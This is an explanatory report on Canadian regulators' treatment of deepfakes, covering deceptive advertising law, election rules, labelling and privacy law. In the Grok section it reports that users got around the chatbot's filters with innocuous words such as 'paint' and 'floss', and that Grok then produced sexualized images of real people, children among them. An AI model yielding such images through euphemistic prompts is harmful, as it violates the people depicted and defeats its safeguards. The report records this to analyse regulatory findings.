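# The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum's joint work on synthetic media and deepfakes

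## The Forum, its paper and the harms it describes

The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum (the Forum) is an informal partnership of four federal regulators responsible for broadcasting and telecommunications, competition, privacy, and copyright. On 18 September 2025 the Forum published "Synthetic media in the digital landscape" (the 2025 paper), in which each regulator considers AI-generated images, video, text and audio from the perspective of its own mandate. A proposed federal AI law had died in Parliament earlier that year, so what Canadian authorities can do about a harmful fake depends a good deal on which older laws apply to it.

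Synthetic media are images, video, text or audio produced artificially, usually with generative AI, which is software that can create new material after training on large collections of examples. A deepfake is a type of synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did, such as a video in which the prime minister appears to recommend a cryptocurrency he has never mentioned. A product review written by a chatbot is synthetic media but not a deepfake. Neither term implies wrongdoing. The law firm DWW points out that people also use deepfake technology to improve video-game characters and to make satire.

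### Four regulators and a light arrangement

The Competition Bureau describes the members' quite different jobs on its page about the Forum. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) is an independent tribunal that holds public hearings on broadcasting and telecommunications and bases its decisions on the record of those hearings. The Competition Bureau is a law enforcement agency that protects competition for the benefit of consumers and businesses. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner oversees compliance with privacy legislation. The Copyright Board, another tribunal, sets the tariffs that users pay for collectively managed copyrights, settles individual disputes over them, and licenses works whose owners nobody can locate.

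The heads of the first three agencies founded the Forum on 8 June 2023. The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum (2023) noted in its founding announcement that all three agencies already enforced Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL). The Copyright Board joined in August 2024, which the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum (2024) announced in September. The chair rotates each year. Matthew Boswell, then Commissioner of Competition, held it first, followed by Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne, as reported in Lexpert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum reports successful first year*. Vicky Eatrides, who heads the CRTC, took over in spring 2025.

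The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum's terms of reference describe it as an informal way for members to exchange practices, do research and solve problems. Participation is voluntary. The Forum has no basis in statute, gives its members no formal advice or direction, and cannot bind them, so each regulator remains accountable for its own mandate. The heads of the four regulators meet once or twice a fiscal year, a working group of officials aims to meet quarterly, and the chair's agency supplies one employee as the secretariat. Joining gave the regulators no new powers, so they may tell each other about enforcement work only as far as their existing powers allow. CASL cases continue under a separate memorandum among the three agencies concerned.

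### What the 2025 paper covers

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada described the paper in a news release, *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum publishes paper on synthetic media* (2025). According to the release, the paper gives an overview of regulation around the world and points for individuals and organisations to consider as the technology develops. Each regulator also weighs the technology's benefits and drawbacks from its own perspective.

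In the release, only the CRTC describes benefits. It sees new tools for Canadian creators of audio and video, possibly at lower cost and with better accessibility, but says creative industries will keep receiving the support they need only if those who adopt the tools are open about it. The Competition Bureau writes about deepfakes that mislead the public, which may violate the deceptive marketing provisions of the Competition Act as well as CASL. It also discusses labelling AI-made content, for people or machines to read, as one response to consumers' growing difficulty in recognizing synthetic content. The Copyright Board covers authorship and fair payment. The Privacy Commissioner's office examines the personal information used to make a deepfake and asks whether the resulting deepfake may be personal information too.

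Digital Policy Alert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum released paper on synthetic media in digital landscape* (2025) is the fullest published summary of the Forum's survey of rules. The foreign material includes the EU's AI Act and American and British efforts at regulation. Digital Policy Alert also names two Canadian documents, neither of which is a law that binds private makers of synthetic media.

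One of them is the AI strategy for the federal public service for 2025 to 2027. The government launched it on 4 March 2025 to speed up and align the adoption of AI in its departments, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Recent developments on AI in federal government institutions* (2025). The strategy covers the government's own use of AI and does not help people whose faces appear in fraudulent advertisements.

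The other, Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, comes closer to the subject. Companies that sign it make commitments organised around six outcomes. According to the AI Governance Tracker, the government launched the code on 27 September 2023 as a stopgap while Parliament considered the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but the code remained in place. In March 2025 the industry minister announced six new signatories and a guide for managers of AI systems, the National Law Review reported. Such a code can shape how a willing company builds its models, but it gives no remedy against a company that has not signed, let alone an anonymous person using a copy of someone else's software.

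Ten months earlier, the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a comparable group, had published *The Future of Synthetic Media* (26 November 2024), a horizon-scanning paper on similar topics that looks three to five years ahead. DRCF staff spoke to other regulators, government, industry, academics and civil society. The paper covers prospects such as personalised content and digital twins as well as disinformation and harmful material, and it outlines watermarking and labelling. The DRCF presents it as a summary of stakeholders' views and states that it does not set out a policy position. The DRCF's members did not settle on a common definition of a deepfake, but in the executive summary they agree that deepfakes are a subset of synthetic media, which they define to include content that AI has only partly generated. That definition covers the many deepfakes that start from real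 footage and replace only the voice and the lips.

The Canadian paper goes further than the British one by including two contributors' interpretations of the statutes they enforce, which businesses can take as notice. The Competition Bureau says that deceptive deepfakes may be unlawful under existing provisions, and the Privacy Commissioner's office says that federal private-sector privacy law governs any use of personal information to make synthetic media.

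They are still readings of existing law rather than proposals. Most of the rest of the official release consists of observations that costs may fall, that consumers struggle to tell real from synthetic, and that authorship has become an open question. The nearest things to recommendations are the CRTC's insistence on transparency and three considerations that the Competition Bureau offers to anyone developing labels. The Bureau notes that labelling is already being examined as a strategy, but it does not commission further study. Neither the release nor Digital Policy Alert's summary mentions a request that Parliament amend a statute, or a plan for the four members to act together against deepfakes. The release does announce a joint workshop and a series of articles, but these are part of the Forum's priorities for its third year and concern digital markets in general.

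### Which harm belongs to whom

Five kinds of harm run through the accounts of the paper, and they map unevenly onto the four mandates.

| Harm | Member with the nearest mandate | What that mandate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | Competition Bureau | False or misleading claims that promote a product or business interest; misleading electronic messages under CASL |
| Effects on competition | Competition Bureau | The same conduct, where it distorts the choices on which honest sellers depend |
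| Loss of privacy | Office of the Privacy Commissioner | A business's use of personal information to make a deepfake |
| Harm to creators | Copyright Board and CRTC | Payment for collectively managed works; the place of Canadian creators in broadcasting |
| Misinformation | None directly | Only cases that also fall under one of the headings above |

The first two rows share a regulator because, as Boswell said when the paper came out, a competitive market needs consumers who can make well-informed decisions. A fake endorsement cheats the buyer and takes a sale from an honest competitor.

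The last row covers disinformation, which Singh (2025) listed first among the regulators' concerns in *Federal regulators warn of privacy, copyright risks from AI-generated media*. Yet none of the four contributions, as the release describes them, deals with political falsehood as such.

Riehl (2026), in *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures*, mentions two deepfakes of Prime Minister Mark Carney that illustrate the difference. In one sort of video, common on Facebook, a fake Carney promotes investment schemes in assets such as cryptocurrency. In another, a fake Carney appears to call for a ban on cars. The first clearly falls within the Competition Bureau's mandate because it uses a false claim to sell something. The second is also false, but it promotes no product or business interest, so the deceptive marketing rules don't cover it.

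The other three members are not much better placed. The Privacy Commissioner could ask how a company obtained and used Carney's face, but whether Carney wants to ban cars is not a privacy question. The Copyright Board sets prices and grants licences, and does not judge whether content is true. The CRTC's broadcasting powers largely do not cover what ordinary users upload to social media. Fake voices on the telephone are probably the clearest exception, though a narrow one, because telecommunications is half of the CRTC's field. Riehl recalls the 2024 robocall in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a presidential primary.

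### Political deepfakes and the new election law

How much the gap matters in practice depends on how common political deepfakes are and how many people watch them. The Canadian evidence on this is mixed.

On 12 November 2026 researchers at McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy described a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that spread divisive content about the trade war between the United States and Canada. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel and colleagues (2026) explain that the operators take video of real influencers, some of them Canadian, add an AI voice and redraw the lips to match, so that the influencers appear to read a script, which is often also written by AI. The researchers counted 3,201 videos since 7 August 2026 and 22.1 million views. That is about 11 videos per account and 6,900 views per video, which suggests that the operation relies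 on volume more than on a single hit, although a few very popular clips could account for much of the total.

The network, or others engaged in the same practice, used the face of Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old who comments on Alberta, Canadian and American politics. Bennett told Serapio (2026), for *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation*, that followers had begun sending in videos with Bennett's face and someone else's words during Alberta's referendum. Serapio reports that the network also pushed content on elections in Quebec and British Columbia and on the US midterms. The McGill researchers concluded that its operators almost certainly work outside North America, possibly in east or south Asia, but could not identify them or establish a motive.

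A view count does not show whether viewers believed a video or were even Canadian. The figure of 22.1 million is also a poor guide to proportion, given how much people watch on these platforms in three months. An earlier research paper that did measure proportion, *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), found that harmful deepfakes drew only 0.12% of all views in its X data on that year's federal election. Most of the deepfakes it detected were benign or unrelated to politics. The detection method flagged 8.66% of the images posted by right-leaning accounts and 4.42% of those posted by left-leaning accounts. Realistic fabrications were less common than other kinds but attracted more engagement.

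The McGill count does not establish that the problem grew between the two studies, because they cover different platforms, kinds of media and years, and one reports a total while the other reports a share. The studies suggest that deepfakes had little reach in the 2025 election conversation on X, but that by late 2026 somebody was able to run hundreds of accounts on stolen faces and collect millions of views. That operation used voice cloning and lip-syncing three thousand times, so both had evidently become cheap enough to use at that scale.

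Parliament has closed part of the gap by amending the Canada Elections Act. The amending law, Bill C-25 (the Strong and Free Elections Act), received royal assent in June 2026. Riehl explains that the older rule against impersonation covered people who falsely claimed that they or someone else was, for example, a candidate. It did not cover someone who doctored a party leader's voice, because that person makes no such claim. The new provision makes it an offence to create or distribute an imitation of a political figure's voice or image if people are likely to take it for the real person and the maker or distributor intends to mislead. It protects candidates, party leaders and the chief electoral officer, among others. Parody and satire are a defence.

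Because of the intent requirement and the defence, a comedian's impression of a party leader stays lawful even if it fools a few viewers. But a prosecutor has to prove what the maker meant, which is harder when the maker posts from an anonymous account and can say afterwards that it was a joke.

The Canada Elections Act fits the fake Carney who wants to ban cars fairly well, but it fits the McGill network poorly. An influencer who talks about politics is not a candidate or a party leader, and a video that attributes false statements to Bennett does not obviously imitate anyone the provision protects. The act also governs federal elections, while the votes in Alberta, Quebec and British Columbia were provincial. The operators also seem to be on another continent. In any case, the Commissioner of Canada Elections enforces the act and is not a member of the Forum.

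Another bill, the Safe Social Media Act, would hold social media and chatbot companies accountable for online harms, rather than the people who make the fakes. It was still in committee when Serapio wrote in mid-November 2026.

### What the Forum did next

In its third year, the Forum prioritized the stakeholder workshop and the articles on digital markets. It delivered both, at least in part, but neither explicitly covered synthetic media again.

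The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's page *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum* lists two new papers for 2026. "Digital Design to Support Informed Consumer Choices" is about how the layout of websites and apps affects people's decisions. Dufresne had already discussed that subject alongside synthetic media at an international event on deceptive design patterns, which are interface tricks that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The second paper, "Canadian Regulatory Perspectives on Principles Informing the Development and Use of AI", is broader, and its place on the list suggests that it came after the workshop.

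The workshop took place in between, on 21 May, according to Singh's *Federal regulators to examine AI impacts on competition, privacy and broadcasting* (2026). The CRTC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum hosting interactive workshop* (2026) invited stakeholders to discuss regulators' perspectives on AI. Singh lists the four heads as panelists: Dufresne, Eatrides, Drew Olsen of the Copyright Board, and Jeanne Pratt, by then interim Commissioner of Competition. People who had not registered could still watch the recordings, according to Lexpert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum workshop will feature regulatory perspectives on AI*. The publication list includes the workshop announcement but no report of the proceedings.

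The Forum's terms of reference let its members talk to each other, but they can't investigate together. Soon after the Forum's launch, Privacy Commissioner Dufresne told a parliamentary committee what would help with deepfakes, according to testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. Dufresne wanted mandatory privacy impact assessments for high-impact AI systems, so that developers would have to assess in advance what deepfake risk they were creating. Dufresne also wanted a right to an explanation of AI decisions and more collaboration among regulators. Dufresne said of the new Forum, "We can't collaborate in investigations, for example." The Privacy Commissioner could run joint investigations with the US Federal Trade Commission and authorities in other countries, but not with Canada's Competition Bureau, a gap Dufresne said would be easy to fix.

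The fake video of Carney selling cryptocurrency shows the effect of the limit Dufresne described. If a company made the video, the Competition Bureau has a deceptive marketing case and the Privacy Commissioner may have a case about the use of Carney's face. Both offices need largely the same evidence about who made the video, what tools they used and who paid for the advertisement. But each has to build its own case, and they can share information only as far as their separate statutes permit.

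The limit on sharing enforcement information probably still applies. The version of the terms of reference that lists the Copyright Board as a member allows such sharing only under existing legal authorities, and the Forum, as an informal body, cannot grant new ones. Only Parliament can do that, and nothing on the Forum's publication list suggests that it has.

Bill C-36, not yet law in November 2026, would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would also administer the Safe Social Media Act. Cole (2026), in *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator*, reports that the federal budget set aside $176.3 million over five years for the new body, and that the government had earlier said it might need up to 18 months to get it running. The commission would then do some of the work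 that the Forum now coordinates between agencies. But the Competition Bureau would remain separate, and the Privacy Commissioner, the Forum member that knows most about faces and voices as personal information, would lose its authority over the companies that use them. The Forum's terms of reference let existing members invite another agency to join if they all agree.

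## Deceptive advertising and the labelling of synthetic media

The Competition Bureau handles most deepfakes used to sell something, and it can do so under false advertising rules that do not mention AI. In its part of the 2025 paper, the Bureau connects those rules to deepfakes and then discusses labelling. The Bureau can use the advertising rules against sellers who lie, but labelling gives viewers a warning even when nobody has lied.

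### The test for a misleading advertisement

Section 74.01 of Canada's *Competition Act* sets out the civil rule against deceptive advertising. It applies to any materially false or misleading representation made to the public to promote a product or business interest. The promotion can be indirect and the representation can take any form, so the rule covers cloned voices as well as printed slogans. According to the Competition Bureau's guide, information is material if it could influence consumers' behaviour, for example by leading them to buy. Courts consider both the literal meaning of a claim and the general impression it gives.

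In a hypothetical case, a Toronto company called Larchmont Yield sells automated trading accounts. It makes a video in which a retired hockey star seems to say that he invested his savings and doubled them in six months, and it pays a social network to show it. The player has never heard of the company. For the last two seconds, small type at the bottom of the screen reads "Simulated testimonial. Results vary."

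The first two parts of the test are easily met. Larchmont showed the video to users of a social network, which makes it a representation to the public, and it did so to sell accounts. According to the guide, nobody needs to prove that the advertisement deceived anyone or that anyone who saw it was in Canada, so the Bureau can act before any investor complains.

The video claims at least two things: that the player backs the company, and that the product doubled someone's money. Under the guide, businesses should not claim a third party's authorisation or association unless it is true. The claim that the player backs the company is false even if the trading accounts are honest and pay well. The claim about doubling money is probably a statement about the product's performance, for which the Act reverses the burden of proof, so Larchmont would have to prove that it had based the claim on an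 adequate and proper test.

An endorsement is material if it could influence consumers, and Larchmont used the hockey player's face because it expected it to do so. Larchmont might argue that the endorsement is not material because no sensible person picks an investment on the basis that a hockey player likes it, but that argument is weak under this test.

The general impression matters when a disclaimer is in small type. The Competition Bureau's *The general impression test* gives the example of an advertisement whose text is literally true but whose photograph misleads. The disclaimer "Simulated testimonial" is also literally true, but a viewer who watches a familiar player talk for half a minute will usually think that the player invested. A court would very likely find the video misleading despite the disclaimer.

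If the player had licensed his face and approved the script, the endorsement would have been genuine, even in the same video made with the same software. Using a deepfake would not then in itself breach the Competition Act. Larchmont would still have to disclose that it paid him, as the Bureau expects of influencer marketing, and the line about his savings would still be false if he never invested. Other laws, including privacy law, govern whether the company may use his likeness at all.

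### Civil and criminal cases

The Competition Bureau can treat the Larchmont video as a civil or a criminal matter. In a civil case, the Bureau does not need to show what the company knew. The Bureau's *Penalties and remedies for non-compliance* explains that civil cases go to the Competition Tribunal, the Federal Court or a provincial or territorial superior court, which decide on a balance of probabilities. A criminal court requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

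Under section 52 of the *Competition Act*, anyone who promotes a product or business interest with a materially misleading public claim commits a crime if they know that the claim is misleading or are reckless about it. The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison and a fine of any size the court chooses, or one year and C$200,000 if prosecutors use the simpler summary procedure. The authorities have to choose between criminal and civil proceedings, because once the Commissioner of Competition has applied for a civil order against someone, nobody can start a prosecution of that person under section 52 on substantially the same facts.

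Deepfakes may make the mental element easier to prove than it is in ordinary advertising cases. A company that overstates a battery's life may have believed its own figures, but whoever typed the hockey player's lines knew he had not said them. The mental element would be harder to prove against a marketer who bought the finished video and asked no questions, and the issue would then be whether the marketer was reckless.

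For the civil penalty, suppose that Larchmont gained C$6 million from the deception and has no earlier orders against it. Section 74.1 of the *Competition Act* caps a corporation's penalty at C$10 million or three times the benefit it derived from the deception, whichever is greater. The maximum penalty is therefore C$18 million, three times Larchmont's gain.

Three times the benefit exceeds the fixed C$10 million once the benefit passes about C$3.3 million. For a repeat offender, the fixed amount is C$15 million, which would not change Larchmont's maximum penalty. If a court cannot reasonably determine the benefit, it uses 3% of the corporation's annual worldwide gross revenue instead of three times the benefit. For a shell company with little revenue, the C$10 million maximum would then apply. For individuals, the maximum is the greater of C$750,000 and three times the benefit.

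The court can also order Larchmont to repay its customers, up to the total they paid for the accounts. If the C$6 million was all customers' money, the company could owe as much as C$24 million. A court might order much less, because the Act requires it to aim for compliance rather than punishment and to consider, among other things, how vulnerable the audience was, how far the advertisement reached and what the company has already refunded. A defendant who proves due diligence avoids both the penalty and the repayment, though the court can still order the conduct to stop. Larchmont could hardly claim due diligence for a testimonial it invented, but an advertising agency that received a forged consent form might be able to.

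A private party can now bring a civil case under the Act, as the Commissioner can, if it first obtains leave. This might suit a competitor or the hockey player himself.

### What CASL adds for electronic messages

Further rules that CASL added to the *Competition Act* have been in force since July 2014. The Competition Bureau reads them as covering email, text messages, social media, direct messages, apps, blogs and internet calls. Section 74.011 of the Act deals separately with misleading sender and subject lines, message content, and locators such as web addresses, and it requires a falsehood to be material only when it appears in the content.

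Suppose Larchmont emails its video with the player's name in the sender line and a link to a site that also uses his name. The Bureau could rely on the false sender line alone, without having to show that the name would sway a buyer. The company breaks the rule when it starts the transmission, even if the message never arrives or the address does not exist.

Another difference is that section 74.01 applies to representations "to the public", while section 74.011, the electronic-message rule, does not contain those words. This may matter more as deepfakes become more personal. A cloned voice that greets one retiree by name and recommends an investment might not be a public representation, but as a voice message it could still break section 74.011. The maximum penalties are the same, but customers can be repaid only where the content misled them.

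### Sellers out of reach

Larchmont is easy to take to court because it has a name, an office and a bank account in Toronto. Many people who run fake endorsements have none of these in Canada. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a 2026 consultation paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, describes an Ottawa couple who lost a significant sum in 2023 after following investment advice from a deepfake of a well-known person. It also cites the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's observation that scammers increasingly use generative AI.

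If Larchmont's owners were anonymous and abroad, the analysis of the video would barely change, but the Bureau would first have to identify them, and a court would then have to make them pay. The *Competition Act* lets a court freeze assets before judgment to preserve money for repaying customers. The court can freeze only property within its jurisdiction, and the applicant needs a strong preliminary case. By the time anyone applied, the court would usually be unable to freeze cryptocurrency in a foreigner's wallet.

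When a foreign seller makes a misleading claim on a physical product or its packaging, the Act treats the Canadian importer as the person who made the claim, but a video streamed from a foreign server has no obvious importer.

The Act's best tool against such a seller is probably a temporary order against a third party. A court can order any person named in the application to stop supplying a product that someone is likely to use for deceptive marketing, or to do anything that could prevent the deception. For example, the Bureau might seek an order requiring an advertising network to close an account. It would have to show that serious harm is likely without the order and that the balance of convenience favours it. The Bureau must normally give 48 hours' notice, and a scammer can open a new advertising account in less time. A court can make an urgent order without notice, but it lasts at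 most seven days unless the court extends it.

Whether a platform could be liable is less clear. Under the Act, making a representation includes permitting someone to make it. A platform that kept running the Larchmont video after complaints might fit that definition, but the Bureau would still have to show that the platform acted to promote a product or business interest. The platform's own advertising revenue might or might not be enough to show this.

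Some expensive deepfake fraud lies outside these rules. The consultation paper cites a KPMG survey of large Canadian businesses in which nearly three-quarters of respondents reported losing between 1% and 5% of annual profits to AI-powered fraud over the previous year. Forged documents and calls imitating company executives were two of the most common methods. Someone who uses a deepfake of a chief executive to tell an employee to transfer money is committing fraud but is not obviously promoting anything, so such cases are mainly a matter for the police.

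### Competition beyond deception

The published accounts of the Bureau's contribution to the 2025 paper focus on deception. The release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada mentions misleading deepfakes, CASL and labels. Digital Policy Alert lists competition among the paper's themes but does not mention market power.

A year and a half earlier, the Competition Bureau's *Artificial intelligence and competition* (2024) had briefly discussed how deepfaked voices, images and videos could make deceptive marketing more convincing and how automation could spread it more widely. The discussion paper is mostly about the structure of AI markets. It describes cloud computing and AI chips as concentrated in a few large firms, and considers whether the cost of computing power and access to private data could keep new developers out. It also discusses how pricing software might help competitors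 to collude.

The 2024 paper is relevant to labelling because a labelling duty imposes costs on developers. In it, the Bureau advised policymakers to keep rules technology-neutral, to watch the burden on small firms and not to inhibit open-source models unnecessarily. A rule requiring every developer to build in a reliable watermark would be easy for Google, which already has one, and harder for a start-up. It might be harder still for an open-source project, since users can alter the code. This is a good reason to design the duty carefully, perhaps varying it by firm size, but a weak reason to reject it altogether.

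### Whether labels work

In the 2025 paper, the Bureau sets out three considerations for developing labels. The federal consultation paper describes the available techniques. A visible label tells the viewer that AI made or altered the content. A hidden watermark changes the content slightly, for instance by adjusting pixels, so that detection software can recognise it. Metadata records a picture's origin and editing elsewhere in the file, without changing the picture. These methods are fairly mature for images, audio and video, but watermarks in text remain easy to remove.

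The visible label is the only one of these that consumers see directly, and Canadian evidence on how well it works is discouraging. *Human or AI*, published in March 2025 by the Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, reports an experiment in which Canadian residents viewed AI-generated content with different kinds of label in a mock version of Facebook. Small labels had no meaningful effect, and only full-screen labels reduced people's exposure to the content.

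A label that fills the screen may reduce exposure more by obstructing viewers than by helping them judge what they see. It would discourage people from watching a harmless AI cartoon as well as a fraudulent endorsement, so it is difficult to justify for everything made or edited with AI. A platform could reserve it for realistic depictions of real people, but would then have to identify those reliably. The experiment's mock feed also lacked the friends, habits and repeated advertisements of a real one, so it provides better evidence against relying on small labels than of how well large ones would work in practice.

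The result also bears on Larchmont's disclaimer. If viewers barely notice small labels, a company will struggle to persuade a court that one changed the general impression of its video. Even a prominent "made with AI" label would not settle the matter, because a licensed version of the video would carry the same label, and viewers could not tell from it whether the player had agreed.

Deciding what to label is also difficult because some content is only partly made with AI. Phones process photographs with AI before saving them, and journalists rewrite AI drafts. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recounts that Meta's early system flagged pictures that people had only retouched, which drew complaints that the label was too broad to be meaningful, and Meta adjusted it. People may learn to ignore labels that appear on everything. If only some content is labelled, they may assume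 that the rest is real, which would help anyone who removes a label. The department acknowledges that determined bad actors can strip or evade the signals.

Labels therefore help people most when creators are honest. They could still help against fraud indirectly if hidden marks let platforms detect content that careless scammers make with mainstream tools, but careful scammers will use tools that leave no mark.

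### Who has to label

Canada does not yet require developers of generative AI, or businesses that use it, to disclose AI-generated content. The 2023 voluntary code recommends that developers provide a free and reliable way to detect what their systems produce. Some platforms, including YouTube and Meta, have their own policies, but platforms typically ask the person posting to declare AI content, which a fraudster has no reason to do.

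Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is still before Parliament. It would require operators of regulated social media services to have adequate measures to label synthetic images, video and audio that people are likely to mistake for real recordings of people, organisations, objects, places or events. The duty would not extend to the AI companies whose tools generate the content, as Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* points out.

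The bill's wording would cover the Larchmont video but not product reviews written by a chatbot, since a review is not a recording. The Competition Act would still apply to those reviews if they misled buyers. Placing the duty on platforms has a practical advantage in fraud cases, because a platform can act without the scammer's cooperation and has some record of who bought a paid advertisement. But the platform would have to recognise unmarked deepfakes, and nothing in the bill would require developers to mark them.

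The EU covers that earlier stage with labelling duties that took effect in August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that machines can detect it, and those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that they did. California, South Korea and China also place duties on AI companies. The Canadian consultation paper notes that most of these regimes are recent, with little evidence so far on whether they have helped the public identify AI content. It also reports that the drafters of an EU code of practice removed or simplified some marking and labelling requirements after concerns about the cost of compliance.

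In a consultation from July to September 2026, the federal government asked whether developers, deployers or others should be responsible, which kinds of content most need a label, and whether existing tools and laws do enough. A parliamentary committee has called for visible, standardised labels on all fully AI-generated content. The government has committed to further work on transparency but not to a labelling law for AI companies.

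## Personal information in deepfakes

Whether Larchmont needed the hockey player's agreement to use his likeness depends mainly on the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector. In its part of the 2025 paper, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (the Office) considers both the inputs and outputs of synthetic media systems. PIPEDA can apply when a developer collects photographs and recordings to train a model, when someone supplies a particular person's likeness to make a deepfake, and when someone publishes the result.

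The Act defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual", which includes a face or a voice. An organisation generally needs the individual's knowledge and consent to collect, use or disclose it. Even with consent, subsection 5(3) allows only purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The organisation must also keep the information as accurate as its purpose requires and protect it with safeguards that match its sensitivity.

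### Collecting material to train a model

Developers need large amounts of information to generate convincing images, copy the timbre and inflection of a voice or imitate a writer's style, according to the 2025 paper as summarised in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Issue sheets on the Study of challenges posed by AI* (2026). Much of it comes from people who have never dealt with the developer. The developer is responsible for what it collects and cannot assume consent just because a photograph is visible online. PIPEDA's exception for publicly available information covers only the categories listed in regulations, such as telephone directories.

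The Office also warns that a model may memorise scraped material and disclose it later. It considers this especially serious for people who thought they were posting to a small audience, or whose information somebody else posted.

The main Canadian decision on training data concerns text. Mondaq's *OpenAI investigation highlights the need for privacy law reform in Canada* describes the joint findings on OpenAI that the federal Office and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta released on 6 May 2026. They found that OpenAI collected too much personal information and handled it without consent, Singh reports. MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT* lists some of the protective measures in the report: masking personal identifiers before training, leaving out sources that are full of personal information (such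 as social media), and training the model to refuse requests for private details.

These measures would be harder to apply to images. A developer can mask a telephone number and still have a useful sentence, but masking every face would remove much of what an image model needs to draw people. Leaving out social media would also remove many ordinary photographs. Refusals are easier to adapt, since a developer can train an image model to reject requests for sexualized pictures of real people.

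The federal and provincial regulators reached different outcomes in the ChatGPT case. MLT Aikins concludes that a company can comply with PIPEDA and still break provincial law, particularly the consent requirements in British Columbia and Alberta. A developer that trains one model for the whole country would therefore need to meet the strictest consent rules that apply to it.

LinkedIn paused AI training on Canadian members' information in November 2024, after media reports and discussions with the Office. It resumed a year later, after agreeing to tell members by email or text that they could opt out. The Office never opened a formal investigation, so the outcome is weak evidence that an opt-out satisfies PIPEDA. An opt-out also does little for someone who has no account but appears in a member's photograph.

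### Using someone's likeness

The Office's fullest account of who is responsible for a deepfake comes from its investigation of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is also available on the social network X. The Office had been investigating X Corp., which runs the network, since February 2025 over the use of Canadians' personal information to train AI models. In January 2026 it extended that investigation to sexualized images made without consent and opened a related investigation of xAI. The findings of 11 June 2026 cover only the images, not the use of personal information for training.

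The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that in July 2025 xAI introduced an image model that was better at preserving the original person's face. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other users. In the following days, users got around the filters with innocuous words such as "paint" and "floss" and had Grok produce sexualized images of real people, some of them children.

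The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated the worldwide total at about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press reports gave 1.8 million for roughly the same period. X Corp. told the Office that it had removed 126 posts following reports from users in Canada. That number excludes unreported posts and images made on Grok's separate app and website, for which xAI could give no figure. The Office took no position on the volume.

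The Office rejected both companies' argument that the user who typed the prompt was the one collecting and using personal information. The companies' privacy policies stated that they collected what users posted or typed in, and the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. They therefore had to ensure that the people depicted had given valid consent, and acknowledged that they had no process for doing so.

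The consent also had to be express. The Office generally requires express consent if the information is sensitive, if the use falls outside the person's reasonable expectations, or if it creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. Sexualized deepfakes meet all three conditions. Someone who shares a holiday photograph with friends does not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image, and the person pictured may not have posted it themselves.

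By the same reasoning, Larchmont would probably need the hockey player's express consent, since a player who gives interviews does not expect a company to use the footage to make him recommend trading accounts. But the Office limited its investigation to sexualized deepfakes because of their particular risks, and it has not yet made a comparable finding about a fake endorsement.

The Office assessed whether the purpose was appropriate using factors from a Federal Court case, *Turner v. Telus Communications*: how sensitive the information was, whether the companies had a legitimate business need, whether they could have met that need less invasively at a comparable cost, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. It accepted that the companies had a legitimate business interest in offering an image editor, but not in offering one that allowed sexualized images of people who had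 not consented. The companies could probably have kept the editor and prevented those images by building in stronger safeguards before launch.

The Office conceded that verifying the consent of everyone in a picture might be impractical on a general-purpose platform. It did not accept this as an excuse, because the companies had created the difficulty themselves. If a company cannot verify consent, it must rely on safeguards that stop the tool from making the image.

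The safeguards at X Corp. and xAI fell well short of that. In its privacy impact assessment, xAI recognized that people could use a model for sexual exploitation, but it rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes as a low risk. X Corp. did not update its assessment to cover the new image model until March 2026. The companies learned of the problem on 28 December and took more than ten days to introduce technical blocks. X Corp. later reported that sexual content violations by Grok had fallen by about half, but the Office could not determine the original number.

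In December 2023, the federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners suggested that making malicious AI content, including deepfakes, would likely be a "no-go zone", meaning a purpose that no reasonable person would accept. The 2025 paper is firmer but narrower, applying the term to collecting or using someone's personal information without consent to generate nude or sexually intimate images of them.

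In February 2026, during the Grok investigation, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada joined privacy regulators from other countries in a statement on AI-generated images. According to the Office, the signatories called on organisations to build in robust safeguards from the outset and to approach regulators proactively. The law firm Carters notes that they also expect companies to be open about how their systems work and how people use them. The statement reminds companies of existing privacy laws and gives the regulators no new powers, so it is probably useful mainly because companies will find it harder to claim later that they were not warned.

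### Whether an invented image is personal information

When a user asked for an image in a public thread on X, Grok's account posted it there. Images made in Grok's own app stayed private unless the user shared a link. Either way, the image showed something that had never happened. The photograph used to make it was clearly personal information, but it is less obvious that the fake is too.

Whether PIPEDA covers the deepfake itself or only the original photograph affects what a victim can do. If the Act covered only the photograph, the victim might have to show which photograph a company had used. A business that published a deepfake made by someone else, without handling the original, might not be responsible under the Act.

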